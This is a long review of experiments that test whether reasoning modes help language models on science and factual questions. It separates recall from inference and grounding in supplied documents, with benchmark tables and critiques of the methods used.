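Reasoning helped at every size and on both tests. On MMLU-Redux, the gain in points shrank as the models grew, mainly because the larger models had fewer errors left. Reasoning removed 20% of the smallest model's errors and 32% of the largest model's. On GPQA Diamond, the smallest model scored close to chance in both modes, and the gain showed no steady trend with size among the larger models.

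The 22.7-point gain of Qwen3-8B stands out, partly because the model scored lower without reasoning than the model half its size. For the same model on GPQA, Wang and colleagues measured a gain of only 11 points in their work on hybrid models, and Li, Liu and colleagues measured no gain, with a score of 55.8% in both modes. The three results come from different prompts and settings, and SciReas uses a larger version of GPQA than the Diamond subset. The results differ mostly in the score *without* reasoning, which ranged from 39% to 56%, while the score with reasoning stayed between 56% and 62%. This pattern would be expected if the "direct" answers contained varying amounts of written working, as the studies of leakage suggest they do.

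The gain also depends on how much effort the developers put into the mode without reasoning. The Qwen team recorded Qwen3-32B's scores during its training. When the model had just learned to switch between modes, it scored 69.0% on GPQA Diamond with reasoning and 50.4% without. A final round of training on general tasks left the score with reasoning almost unchanged at 68.4% but raised the score without it to 54.6%, so the apparent benefit of reasoning fell from 18.6 to 13.8 points.

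### Training one model in two ways

Training separate copies of a base model avoids the problem of an off mode that developers neglected. Boizard and colleagues did this and tested the copies on 18 benchmarks. They found that reasoning traces were worth the extra computation only on open-ended tasks and only in models with at least 7 billion weights.

Even there, when the team trained models on direct answers and reasoning traces in sequence, with traces making up only 25% to 50% of the material, the models kept most of the gain in accuracy and used much less computation. Comparing a model trained only on direct answers with one trained only on traces therefore exaggerates how much a developer needs to rely on long traces.

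*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) tests models on a related task, predicting which research ideas will succeed, rather than on scientific question answering. Turning on reasoning raised Qwen3's accuracy by about 5 points, and GPT-5 improved with each increase in reasoning effort, though by less each time. But a chain-of-thought prompt lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1, a standard model, from 30.0% to 27.4%.

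Training improved accuracy far more than turning reasoning on. On a second set of such questions, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 2.7% without reasoning and 20.1% with it. After training on direct answers it scored 63.4%, and the best of several versions trained to reason scored 67.5%. Reasoning therefore added about 4 points after training, compared with 17 before. The low untrained scores probably reflect answers in the wrong form as much as bad forecasts.

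### Questions on supplied papers

Most of the scores so far come from closed-book questions. For contextual questions, the most useful on/off results are in the *FlagEval Findings Report*. Its team wrote 103 questions by hand about 30 recent preprints. Each model received the source text of a paper, usually no more than 128,000 tokens long. Most questions ask for one or more facts from the paper, while some require calculating something or finding mistakes in a table.

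The next table compares these results with those for the 41 college questions. For the GPT-5 models, "off" means minimal effort and "on" means high effort. Scores are percentages.

| Model | College questions, off | College questions, on | Preprints, off | Preprints, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.3 | 62.8 | 88.3 | 89.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 54.3 | 54.9 | 82.3 | 84.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 51.8 | 57.3 | 86.7 | 82.8 |
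| Qwen3-235B | 40.9 | 47.0 | 69.9 | 79.9 |
| GPT-5 | 40.9 | 75.6 | 76.2 | 79.6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 40.2 | 73.8 | 76.2 | 78.9 |

On average, reasoning added 16 points on the college questions and 2.6 on the preprints. Scores without reasoning were already much higher on the preprints, which left less room for improvement. That explains only part of the difference, because reasoning also removed a larger share of the errors on the college questions (about 30%, against 13% on the preprints). The team had also filtered the college questions for difficulty, which tends to widen gaps between scores.

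The individual results are uncertain because the test is small. Qwen3-235B's gain of 10 points is about ten questions. If reasoning corrected 15 answers and made 5 wrong, the McNemar test would give p = 0.04, but with more changes in both directions the result would no longer be significant. DeepSeek-V3.1's loss of 3.9 points is four questions. Even if those four were the only answers that changed, p would be 0.125. The loss could easily be chance, so it is stronger evidence that reasoning brought no large gain than that it did harm.

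DeepSeek's R1 scored 86.7% on the preprints and V3 scored 77.9%. R1 also led V3 on SciCUEval. V3.1, a later hybrid, matched R1's score on the preprints with its reasoning mode off, so it did not need a long trace to do as well. This makes it more likely that part of R1's lead over V3 on supplied material comes from its training.

No model in the FlagEval tests reached 90% on the preprints. Gemini 3 Pro, which answered every college question correctly, scored 82.5%. Models may still be able to get better at reading preprints, but a program marked the answers by looking for key points, so some answers marked wrong could be correct but in a form the program didn't expect.

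The *Qwen3 Technical Report* found that reasoning slightly lowered scores on RULER, an even simpler task in which a model mainly has to find pieces of information planted in long artificial texts. RULER isolates something close to locating, though it doesn't test scientific question answering. With reasoning on, the average score fell at all six model sizes in the report, by between 1.7 and 5.0 points. Qwen3-235B fell from 95.0% to 92.2%. The Qwen team suggests that a trace offers little benefit when a task only requires finding something, and may even interfere. The team had limited traces to 8,192 tokens, and cutting them off could also have caused some wrong answers. The one clear exception to the decline was on texts of 64,000 tokens, where Qwen3-4B improved from 77.8% to 83.0%.

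With reasoning on, Qwen3-235B did better on the preprints and worse on RULER. These results are compatible if its gain came from preprint questions that require combining information or calculating. The FlagEval team also thought reasoning models did better on such questions. Similarly, R1's lead on SciCUEval was 3 points for locating information and 23 points for integrating it.

### Clinical notes with reasoning and retrieval

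None of these experiments varies reasoning and supplied material independently. Faisal (2026) did so in *When Reasoning Hurts*, but the task was to turn a doctor-patient conversation into a clinical note with four fixed sections for the patient's account, the doctor's observations, the assessment and the plan. This is writing rather than question answering, but it depends on supplied evidence because the note should contain only what the conversation supports.

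Faisal ran three models from 2026 on 326 conversations under four conditions, with reasoning on or off and retrieval on or off. With retrieval on, the model also received one example from the training data, chosen for its similarity to the current conversation. The example served as a template for style and structure and contained no facts about the patient. The scores below range from 0 to 1 and average seven automatic measures of how closely a note resembles a reference note.

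| Model | Neither | Reasoning only | Retrieval only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.515 | 0.454 | 0.527 | 0.484 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.506 | 0.500 | 0.521 | 0.512 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.498 | 0.494 | 0.517 | 0.506 |

Reasoning lowered the average score of every model, with or without the example. The losses were tiny for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and for Gemma-4-E4B, a small model from Google, but substantial for GPT-5.4. All four conditions use the same conversations, so the effect of reasoning can be compared with and without the example. For GPT-5.4, it was 0.454 − 0.515 = −0.061 without the example and 0.484 − 0.527 = −0.043 with it. Showing the model one good note therefore reduced the loss by about 30%. That would make sense if reasoning had led GPT-5.4 away from the expected form, which an example can restore.

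The automatic measures score a note higher when it uses the same words as the reference, so a sound note in a different style scores badly. To check this, Faisal had two language models grade the notes from 1 to 5 on criteria such as faithfulness, coverage and safety. Both also graded GPT-5.4's notes higher without reasoning, by 0.8 and 1.1 points when it had no example. But both graders saw the reference note, so they may also have favored notes that resembled it, and no clinician graded the notes.

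The size of GPT-5.4's loss is less certain than its direction. The published averages weight three collections of conversations equally, although the one with the largest loss has only 10 conversations in the test. Weighting every conversation equally reduces the loss from 0.061 to about 0.041. The confidence interval for GPT-5.4's scores is also about four times as wide with reasoning as without it, which suggests that some notes were very poor while many were nearly as good as those written without reasoning. Cut-off or incomplete notes could produce that pattern.

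Some evidence from tasks closer to question answering supports the result. Faisal cites a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues that tested 95 language models on 87 clinical text understanding tasks. Chain-of-thought prompts consistently lowered the performance of 86.3% of the models, which Wu and colleagues attributed to clinical records being noisy and fragmented. However, the study used prompts rather than trained reasoning modes, and the *Forecast Research Success* experiments show that the two can have opposite effects on the same task.

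## Experiments that separate recalled knowledge from inference

Comparing scores with reasoning on and off can't show whether a gain on closed-book science questions comes from better recall or better inference. To separate the two, researchers have to control one of them, for example by giving the model the facts or by asking questions that require only recall. The experiments that supply facts use science questions, but the recall-only experiments use general knowledge, such as the year in which someone won an award.

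### How KRUX works

Li and colleagues, who built the SciReas suite, applied a method called KRUX to its questions. A model first answers a question, and DeepSeek-R1 rewrites its reasoning trace as a list of standalone facts, leaving out anything specific to the question. The researchers then give the model they want to test the same question with this list placed before it. If the facts raise its score, it either lacked them or had failed to recall them. If it still answers wrongly, the problem is more likely to be inference.

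In slides about the project, Li and colleagues use the example of a question that asks why an AC motor on a variable-frequency supply needs a variable voltage. One fact from the trace is that induction motors work best at a constant ratio of voltage to frequency. A model given this fact must still infer the correct option, which is that varying the voltage prevents magnetic saturation.

The team tested Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and three versions of each that it had trained on R1's traces: one on traces for mathematics, one on traces for science questions and one on both. The table gives percentage scores on three multiple-choice tests. The baseline, "Own facts", uses facts from the tested model's own trace.

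| Model | GPQA, own facts | GPQA, R1's facts | MMLU-Pro, own facts | MMLU-Pro, R1's facts | LabBench, own facts | LabBench, R1's facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.2 | 47.2 | 59.0 | 68.9 | 30.9 | 41.4 |
| Trained on science | 41.6 | 52.5 | 64.7 | 69.7 | 31.8 | 43.8 |
| Trained on mathematics | 39.5 | 53.5 | 66.9 | 74.0 | 30.2 | 41.2 |
| Trained on both | 40.8 | 54.5 | 65.7 | 71.6 | 33.8 | 43.9 |
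| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.1 | 43.6 | 47.7 | 60.5 | 34.4 | 42.3 |
| Trained on both | 39.4 | 54.7 | 63.8 | 72.7 | 36.6 | 48.7 |

Qwen2.5-7B scored 35.27% on GPQA without added facts and 47.19% with facts from R1. The best of its three reasoning-trained versions scored 41.63% without those facts. Adding the facts therefore raised the score about twice as much as training the model to reason at length. Li and colleagues conclude that recalling relevant knowledge is a major bottleneck for these models.

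The trained versions improved further with the same facts, to between 52.50% and 54.46%. On GPQA, their advantage over the original model was 5 to 7 points whether the models used their own facts or R1's. If long reasoning only improved recall, R1's facts should have removed most of that advantage, so the trained versions were apparently also better at drawing conclusions from the facts in front of them. The results on the other tests are less clear. On MMLU-Pro, R1's facts cut the advantage from between 6 and 8 points to between 1 and 5, and on LabBench the trained Qwen models had little advantage in either condition.

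The paper prints identical scores for the trained versions in two tables, although they are listed with no added facts in one and with their own added facts in the other. This discrepancy hardly affects the comparison, because the Qwen version trained on both kinds of trace scored 40.63% on GPQA without added facts in a separate result, close to the 40.81% in both tables.

### Training on mathematics alone

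Training on mathematics raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on GPQA by about 4 points, although the training material contained no biology or chemistry. The mathematics problems may have taught the model facts that also help in science, or practice in long reasoning may have improved its recall of what it already knew.

To test the first explanation, the researchers had a language model turn each fact in the mathematics-trained model's traces into a multiple-choice question with four to six wrong options. On the questions from GPQA traces, the original Qwen scored 72.3% and the mathematics-trained version 73.0%. On those from MMLU-Pro traces, they scored 82.5% and 81.5%. Llama and its mathematics-trained version also scored within about 2 points of each other. The training does not seem to have added much knowledge.

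The team then gave the mathematics-trained model's facts to the original Qwen model. On MMLU-Pro, the original model scored 59.0% with its own facts and 63.7% with the trained model's facts, an increase of more than half the difference between 59.0% and the trained model's score of 66.9%. The original model could recognise most of these facts in a multiple-choice question, so it probably scored lower because it had not produced them unprompted.

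This is good evidence for better recall, with two reservations. Recognising a fact among several options is easier than producing it, so the test shows only that the model had stored something about the fact. MMLU-Pro also contains many calculations, so a useful "fact" may be the formula that solves the problem. The same training barely helped Qwen on the few SciReas-Pro questions without numbers, where better recall should have helped more.

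### Do the facts give away the answer?

R1 is a much stronger model than Qwen2.5-7B, and its trace contains the facts it used for that question. Choosing those facts is part of solving the problem, so a list of them may show how to reach the answer even when it doesn't include the answer.

One printed example shows how small the difference can be. The GPQA question describes a therapy that makes cells skip a faulty section of a gene and asks which of four structures is not involved. One option is R-loops, which are hybrids of RNA and DNA. R1's list includes the claim that R-loops "are not directly involved in spliceosome-mediated splicing", the process that the therapy blocks. It also describes the tail that cells add to RNA, another option, as unrelated to exon skipping. These are general statements about biology, but they come close to ruling options in or out. The list from Qwen2.5-7B's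 own trace includes a more direct claim, that using the drug to cause exon skipping "does not involve R-loops".

Li and colleagues made four checks for leaks of this kind:

- They read the facts from 300 traces and judged that none exposed the final answer. The R-loop example suggests that their standard was lenient.
- They gave each model the facts from its own trace, which left its score almost unchanged (35.3% and 34.2% on GPQA for Qwen). This shows that the extraction step did not add outside help. It can't rule out leaks from R1's traces, because a leak from a model's own trace would only repeat the answer it was already going to give.
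- They repeated the extraction with two other models. R1's facts still raised Qwen's GPQA score by 8.5 and 11.7 points, compared with 13.0 when R1 did the extraction. The result does not depend on the extractor, but all three worked from the same traces.
- They mixed the facts for each MMLU-Pro question with facts from five other questions in the same subject. Qwen's gain fell from 9.8 to 5.9 points and Llama's from 12.8 to 10.4.

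Li and colleagues present the last result as evidence that the facts are general knowledge, since mixing in facts from other questions should have obscured hints about any single solution. However, the prompt still contained the matching facts, so a model could find and use any hints in them. A stricter test would remove the matching facts and keep only those from other questions. The team describes the gain from R1's facts as an upper bound.

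### Stored traces from other questions

An experiment by Gokdemir, Getty and colleagues (2025), in *Automated MCQA Benchmarking at Scale*, comes closer to that stricter test. They built a library of reasoning traces in cancer and radiation biology and let small language models search it. To do this, they split about 22,500 papers and abstracts into passages, had GPT-4.1 write a multiple-choice question from each passage, and kept the best 16,680 questions. GPT-4.1 then wrote out its reasoning on every question without the final answer. Eight models with 1 to 14 billion weights answered the questions with no added material, with passages from the papers, or with stored traces.

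On these questions, traces helped every model more than passages did. TinyLlama, the smallest, scored 17.6% alone, 43.4% with passages and up to 71.0% with traces. But GPT-4.1 wrote the traces for these same questions and often ruled out the wrong options one by one, so a model that retrieved the matching trace could find the answer by elimination.

The outside test consisted of the 335 usable questions in an exam guide from ASTRO, an American society for radiation oncology. The stored traces concerned other questions, so they could not have been written to fit these answers. Averaged over the eight models, accuracy was 47% without added material, 54% with passages and 58% with traces. On the 189 questions that GPT-5 had classified as not mathematical, the averages were 55%, 59% and 73%, and all eight models scored higher with traces than with passages.

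On the remaining 146 questions, however, traces helped less than passages. The averages imply that the models got about 37% of these right alone, 47% with passages and 39% with traces. Llama 3 8B fell from about 55% to 20% with traces. Another model's reasoning seems to have supplied useful knowledge but little help with new calculations, and it sometimes lowered accuracy. The overall advantage of traces is also somewhat inflated, because Gokdemir and colleagues stored them in three styles and reported the best style for each model on the exam.

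The result supports the idea that a reasoning trace contains knowledge other models can use. It doesn't show how much a model's own trace improves its recall, since the knowledge came from GPT-4.1.

### Matched problems from different sciences

KRUX keeps the question the same and changes the facts available. Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026), in *ISOSCI*, kept the reasoning steps the same and changed the subject. Their test consists of 144 pairs of problems from physics, chemistry, biology and earth science. One problem in a pair might ask for the pressure of 2 moles of gas at 300 K in 49.2 litres, and the other for the pH of a weak acid:

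P = nRT / V = 2.0 × 0.0821 × 300 / 49.2 = 1.0 atm

pH = −log √(KₐC) = −log √(0.000018 × 0.10) = 2.9

Both problems require the model to recall a formula, insert the values and calculate, but the formulas differ. Reasoning should help with both problems if it improves the procedure, but may help with only one if it improves recall.

The team started from about 2,200 problems, most of them from existing tests such as GPQA Diamond. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote partner problems in other subjects. Three language models then rated each pair on whether the two problems had the same logic, needed different knowledge, were equally difficult and were complete. Of 429 candidate pairs, 217 passed, and the team kept 144 to balance the subjects.

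The measure counts only the pairs in which the reasoning setting solved at least one problem that the standard setting missed:

p = (pairs with a gain on one problem) / (pairs with a gain on one or both)

Across five comparisons of models or settings, reasoning helped on only one problem in 63 pairs and on both problems in 6. From this ratio (63/69), Abdaljalil and colleagues conclude that 91.3% of the gains depend on knowledge and that, on short problems, reasoning works mainly as an extended form of knowledge retrieval.

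That conclusion doesn't follow, because gains that had nothing to do with knowledge would give a similar figure. Suppose reasoning corrects a small share g of all problems, independently of which pair they belong to. Then the expected value is

p = 2g(1 − g) / [2g(1 − g) + g²] = 2(1 − g) / (2 − g)

In the five comparisons, reasoning produced gains on 75 of 1,440 problems, a rate (g) of 0.052. If these gains were distributed by chance, only one problem would have gained in about 97% of the pairs with any gain. The observed share (p) was lower, at 91.3%. Six pairs had gains on both problems, compared with about two expected by chance. If anything, this is a slight sign that reasoning also improved a procedure that the two problems in a pair shared.

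Switching reasoning on in the same model also produced no overall gain. With reasoning on, Qwen3-32B solved 21 problems that it had missed with reasoning off, but missed 20 that it had solved. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the numbers were 8 and 9. The prompt told the models to think step by step in both settings, so even the "off" answers contained written reasoning. The gains that the measure counts may be mostly random variation between two similar conditions.

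Another weakness is that Qwen3-32B gave no usable answer to 88 of the 288 problems with reasoning on and 86 with it off. On GPQA Diamond, it scored 29.8% with reasoning on, compared with 68.4% in the Qwen team's own tests. Some of the problems are also faulty. In one printed pair, the correct answer to a question about salt solutions is about 0.878, but the answer key gives 0.6247, which is the answer to the partner problem. Both problems in that pair also rely on the same statistics theorem, although they are supposed to require different knowledge.

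Pairing problems this way is still promising, but researchers would need a reasoning gain well above the noise, and they would need to compare the share of one-sided gains with the share expected by chance.

### Facts that require no inference

Simple factual questions avoid much of this difficulty because they require almost no inference, but most of them are not about science. SimpleQA covers topics from science to television, but a typical question asks who received a certain engineering award in 2010. The results therefore concern recall of general facts, which may differ from recall of mechanisms or formulas.

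In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B with reasoning on and off. They used 1,000 questions from SimpleQA-Verified, a corrected version of SimpleQA, and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, whose questions are fixed templates filled with different names. For each question, they collected up to 100 answers in each setting and calculated pass@k, the probability that at least one of k answers is correct.

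Reasoning raised pass@k for all three models on both tests. The gain was often larger with many attempts than with one, and in some cases, such as Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified, pass@k nearly doubled. Reasoning therefore produced correct answers that almost never appeared without it, as well as making likely answers slightly more likely.

About 90% of the SimpleQA-Verified questions require only one fact. The researchers compared these with the questions labelled as needing several steps or some reasoning, and found no sign that the more complex ones benefited more. There were few complex questions, so the comparison could have missed a moderate difference. Their summary measure also averages the relative gains in pass@k with weights proportional to k, so the gain with 100 attempts counts 100 times as much as the gain with one, even though most users ask only once.

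### Filler, related facts and false facts

The same team then looked for the cause of the gain in Gemini 2.5 Flash. They replaced its reasoning trace with the phrase "Let me think." repeated to the same length, then had the model answer. With reasoning off, the model had answered 20.6% of the SimpleQA-Verified questions correctly, and the filler raised this to 26.2%. On EntityQuestions, accuracy rose from 45.7% to 55.4%. A single "Let me think." helped less, so the gain did not come only from being in reasoning mode.

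Even meaningless tokens give the model more computation, and it can apparently use some of that to find a fact. With its normal traces, the model scored about 27.9% and 56.9%, so filler seems to account for most of the gain in single-attempt accuracy. Filler falls further behind normal traces when pass@k allows many attempts. On SimpleQA-Verified, results improved with more filler up to about 2,000 tokens and then declined.

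To test whether the content of a trace also matters, Gekhman and colleagues extracted its facts and removed any that repeated the question or linked it to the correct answer or the model's own answer. They tested the remaining facts in two ways, giving them to the model with reasoning off and putting them in place of the trace. Both versions clearly beat filler of similar length. On EntityQuestions, replacing the trace with a short list of facts worked as well as keeping the full trace.

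In one example, researchers asked a model to name the tenth king of Nepal. With reasoning off, it gave the wrong name. With reasoning on, it listed the kings in order and correctly answered Birendra. The researchers then deleted the statement about the tenth king and gave the model the rest of the list. It answered correctly with reasoning off. When they replaced the list with filler, it named the seventh king. The researchers call this effect factual priming, in which related facts make the needed one easier to produce.

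This is stronger evidence than KRUX in two respects. The model that answers also supplies the facts, so no stronger model chooses them, and the researchers explicitly filtered out statements of the answer. Still, a list of nine kings makes the next one easy to predict, so it may do more than help the model recall the answer.

The facts a model writes in its reasoning trace can also be false. The team had Gemini 2.5 Flash check each extracted fact with a web search. On SimpleQA-Verified, traces with only correct facts led to a correct answer 41.4% of the time, compared with 26.4% for traces with at least one false fact. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

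Much of this gap arises because hard questions produce both false facts and wrong answers. The gap was smaller when the researchers compared traces for the same question. The fitted slopes of 0.84 and 0.86 suggest that a false fact reduced the rate of correct answers by roughly 15% in relative terms, compared with the 36% and 55% suggested by the overall figures. Even the smaller effect might not be causal, since reasoning that has already gone wrong may lead the model to state a false fact.

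Choosing only traces whose facts passed the check would raise accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. This method currently has limited practical value, because anyone who can run a web search on every fact could also search for the answer.

### Stored facts that direct answers miss

If reasoning improves recall, it should help mainly with facts that the model has stored. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* on 13 models, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A model may answer wrongly because it never stored the fact (an empty shelf) or because it stored the fact but can't recall it (a lost key).

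The researchers can't look inside commercial models, so they test whether a model has stored a fact by recreating the context in which the fact probably appeared in its training data. They show the model the Wikipedia passage up to the point where the fact appears and ask it to continue the sentence or answer a question. The model gives eight responses with reasoning off. If more than half of the gradable responses to either task are correct, the researchers count the fact as stored.

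The test for knowing a fact is stricter, because the model must pass the same threshold on four questions, two in each direction, without the passage. For example, if the fact is that the band Oasis played its first show at the Boardwalk club, the model must name the club when asked about the band and the band when asked about the club.

By these definitions, the strongest models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall about a quarter to a third of all the facts without reasoning, but only 11% to 12% with it. Among models trained to reason, turning reasoning on recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts that direct answers had missed, but only 5% to 20% of the facts that the models did not seem to have stored.

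The gain was largest where direct recall was weakest. Reasoning raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall of stored facts by 20.1 points for the least visited Wikipedia pages and by 11.3 for the most visited. GPT-5 gained 19 points on questions that reversed the order of the original text and 12 on those that followed it. The models also became more consistent across the eight responses, so the improvement did not come from more varied guesses.

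The exact recovery rate depends on the definitions. A model that gets three of the four questions right every time but the last one right only 40% of the time is counted as not knowing the fact, and a small improvement would change that. Some of the recovered facts were therefore probably already close to the threshold for being known. The passage may also help models guess a fact, which would make them appear to store more facts than they do. Neither problem easily explains the whole difference between stored and missing facts, though facts that a model has not stored are also likely to be further from the threshold.

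This study supports *Thinking to Recall*, but the two are not fully independent, because they come from the same groups at Google Research and the Technion and share two authors. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (Ma and Hewitt, 2026) provides evidence from other researchers. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B scored 45.2% with an empty reasoning block and 60.1% with normal reasoning. Olmo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, rose from 41.4% to 55.1%. A 1.5-billion-weight model trained on R1's responses rose only from 11.8% to 12.7%, perhaps because such a small model has few facts to recover.

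Ma and Hewitt also trained GPT-OSS-20B to reason about trivia by rewarding correct answers. Its TriviaQA score rose from 60.1% to 70.0%, and its score on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, rose from 30.7% to 34.9%. On the much more obscure facts in SimpleQA, the change from 3.5% to 4.1% was not statistically significant. The reasoning remained short, averaging 94 tokens before training and 107 after. After training, the model often named the right answer sooner, but its reasoning did not look more logical.

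### Switching reasoning on and making it longer

These results seem to conflict with *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025). Zhao, Hooi and Ng tested 14 reasoning models on general knowledge without documents or search. They used SimpleQA, FACTS Parametric (which resembles everyday search queries) and FRAMES (whose questions combine several facts). Depending on the model, they raised the reasoning effort, allowed more reasoning tokens, or added the word "Wait" whenever the model was about to stop.

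For most models, longer reasoning did not consistently improve accuracy. OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at high effort as at low, but its accuracy barely changed. GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-20B gained 3 to 5 points on FRAMES between low and medium effort but no more at high effort. The clearest exceptions were Google's Gemini 2.5 models, whose SimpleQA scores rose by more than 6 points when their reasoning limit increased from 256 to 1,024 tokens. At the lower limit, they often ran out of tokens before finishing.

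Different baselines explain most of the conflict. *Thinking to Recall* and *Empty Shelves* compare reasoning with no reasoning, whereas Zhao and colleagues' main experiments compare long reasoning with shorter reasoning. In an additional experiment, Zhao and colleagues compared a modest amount of reasoning with reasoning turned off or at GPT-5's minimal setting. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

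| Model | SimpleQA, off | SimpleQA, on | FRAMES, off | FRAMES, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1 | 41.4 | 14.6 | 64.9 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0 | 22.1 | 22.0 | 47.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6 | 22.4 | 16.9 | 32.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0 | 25.9 | 50.4 | 52.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8 | 3.3 | 8.3 | 17.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.0 | 3.4 | 8.6 | 18.3 |

GPT-5 doubled its SimpleQA score with an average of 477 reasoning tokens. When it wrote ten times as many, its score on a measure combining accuracy with the share of attempted questions it got right stayed at about 52%. The first few hundred tokens seem to recover most of the facts that reasoning can recover. The two small Qwen3 models gained nothing on SimpleQA, probably because they had not stored such obscure facts. They improved on FRAMES, where reasoning can also help combine facts.

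Some of the gains come from models attempting more questions. The prompt told most models to say "I don't know" unless they were sure. With reasoning on, Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted 71% of the SimpleQA questions instead of 42%, but the share of its attempts that were correct hardly changed, at 32% instead of 30%. Only GPT-5's result is clear evidence of better recall. With reasoning on, it attempted 56% of the questions instead of 45%, and the share of its attempts that were correct rose from 45% to 74%.

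Longer reasoning often produced more wrong answers. The share of SimpleQA questions that GPT-OSS-20B answered wrongly rose by 25 percentage points from low to high effort, and 95% of the new wrong answers were to questions it had declined at low effort. In one trace, the model first wrote that a researcher had received an honour "maybe in 2005", then made up supporting details and became fairly confident in the year, which was wrong. Other models gave fewer wrong answers at high effort, but xAI's Grok-3 mini did so mainly because it declined more questions.

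Zhao and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why longer reasoning must eventually stop helping. Let A be the correct answer to a question c, M the trained model and R its final response after any amount of reasoning. Then

I(A; R | c) ≤ I(A; M | c)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. Reasoning can only process what is already in the weights, so the response cannot contain more information about the answer than the model does. If m answers are equally likely beforehand and I is the information in the model, measured in bits, it follows that

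probability of a wrong answer ≥ 1 − (I + 1) / log₂ m

A stranger's birthday has 365 possible dates, so log₂ m is 8.5. If the model has no information about the birthday, at least 88% of its answers will be wrong, however long it reasons. With 4 bits of information, the minimum falls to 41%. If the model has stored the date completely, the formula sets no minimum. The theory therefore explains why reasoning recovers few missing facts, but it doesn't predict how many stored facts reasoning will recover or how many tokens that will take.

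The benefit of more reasoning can depend on whether the model has access to new information. On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of questions about hard-to-find facts, GPT-5 mini's accuracy rose from 41.2% to 53.0% with more reasoning when it had a search tool. Without the tool, its accuracy did not change, even with nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens.

GPT-5 showed a similar early gain on science questions, making most of its improvement on the FlagEval team's college questions by low effort. On SciReas, higher effort helped more on questions with numbers. A chemist who only needs a model to recall a half-life will probably get most of the benefit from a short trace. If she also needs a long calculation based on that half-life, further reasoning is more likely to be worthwhile.

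## Experiments that change the supplied evidence

Better recall can be a drawback when a user supplies a document, because the model may answer from memory instead. SciCUEval attributes models' better use of the supplied text to reasoning, but it does not test whether they answer from memory. Other researchers have tested this by changing the supplied evidence. Most of these tests use general knowledge, and the few that use scientific papers do not compare reasoning on with reasoning off.

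### What an edited table can show

A grounded answer should change when the decisive evidence changes and stay the same when a distractor changes. Suppose the chemist's table gives a half-life at 70 °C of 40 minutes for orvase and 120 minutes for the mutant. A model correctly answers that 1/8 of orvase's activity remains after two hours. She then changes the 40 to 24 and asks again in a new conversation. Two hours contain five half-lives of 24 minutes, so the answer should now be 1/32.

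| Answer after the edit | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| 1/32 | The model used the edited entry and calculated correctly |
| 1/8 | The model answered from memory |
| 1/2 | The model read the mutant's half-life, a locating error |
| 1/16 or 1/64 | The model used the edited entry but miscounted the halvings, an inference error |
| "The table does not say" | The model missed the entry or did not trust it |

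Researchers have to choose the new value carefully, because a calculation error could produce the same answer as recall. With the earlier edit to 60 minutes, a model that read the entry but miscounted the halvings could answer 1/8 and appear to have answered from memory.

She also needs a control. If she restores the 40 and changes the mutant's half-life to 60 minutes, the answer should remain 1/8. A model that now answers 1/4 is using the wrong row. If a model's answers change even when an edit is irrelevant, a change after the relevant edit is weak evidence that it relies on the supplied data.

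A researcher could test a reasoning mode by editing many tables and running the same model on them with reasoning on and off. More correct answers with reasoning on would not by themselves show better grounding in the tables, because reasoning may only have reduced counting errors. Better grounding would also reduce the share of answers that match the original tables.

### Questions with and without documents

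*Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox* varies how much evidence a model receives, not what the evidence states. Its developers, from ByteDance and the research community M-A-P, had doctoral students write questions based on theoretical papers from 2023 to 2025. For each question, the students listed the concepts needed for the answer, such as theorems and formulas. They then collected papers that explain these concepts and papers on the same topic that don't help. Each question comes with an average of 6.5 documents, none of which states the answer.

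The team ran 14 models in four settings. The table gives the average accuracy and three of the models, in per cent.

| What the model receives | Average | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 55.9 | 65.8 | 64.2 | 49.3 |
| Question and needed concepts | 75.4 | 83.8 | 80.9 | 72.4 |
| Question and relevant documents | 62.9 | 71.4 | 68.3 | 52.0 |
| Question, relevant documents and distractors | 51.2 | 71.1 | 53.7 | 40.0 |

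Supplying the concepts raises the score by 19.5 points over the question alone, which measures the effect of missing knowledge. Replacing the concepts with the documents that contain them lowers the score by 12.5 points, because the model then has to find and extract them. Adding distractors lowers it by another 11.7 points.

These labels are approximate. A list of exactly the right concepts also hints at the method, as R1's facts did in the KRUX experiments, so some of the 19.5 points may come from that hint. The question-alone score also reflects more than memory. The students kept only questions that a model such as R1 had answered wrongly three times without the concepts, yet the 14 models solved more than half of them. Newer models can probably derive many of the answers.

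All 14 models did better with the relevant documents than with the question alone. When distractors were present, all except GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash did worse than with the question alone. The team suggests that a model given documents can abandon a workable approach based on memory without finding a secure new one.

Truncation may be a simpler explanation for part of the loss. The full set of documents was too long for some models, so the team's software removed the middle of any text longer than 30,000 characters. If this limit applied to the whole set of documents, adding distractors would have pushed some of the needed passages out of the prompt.

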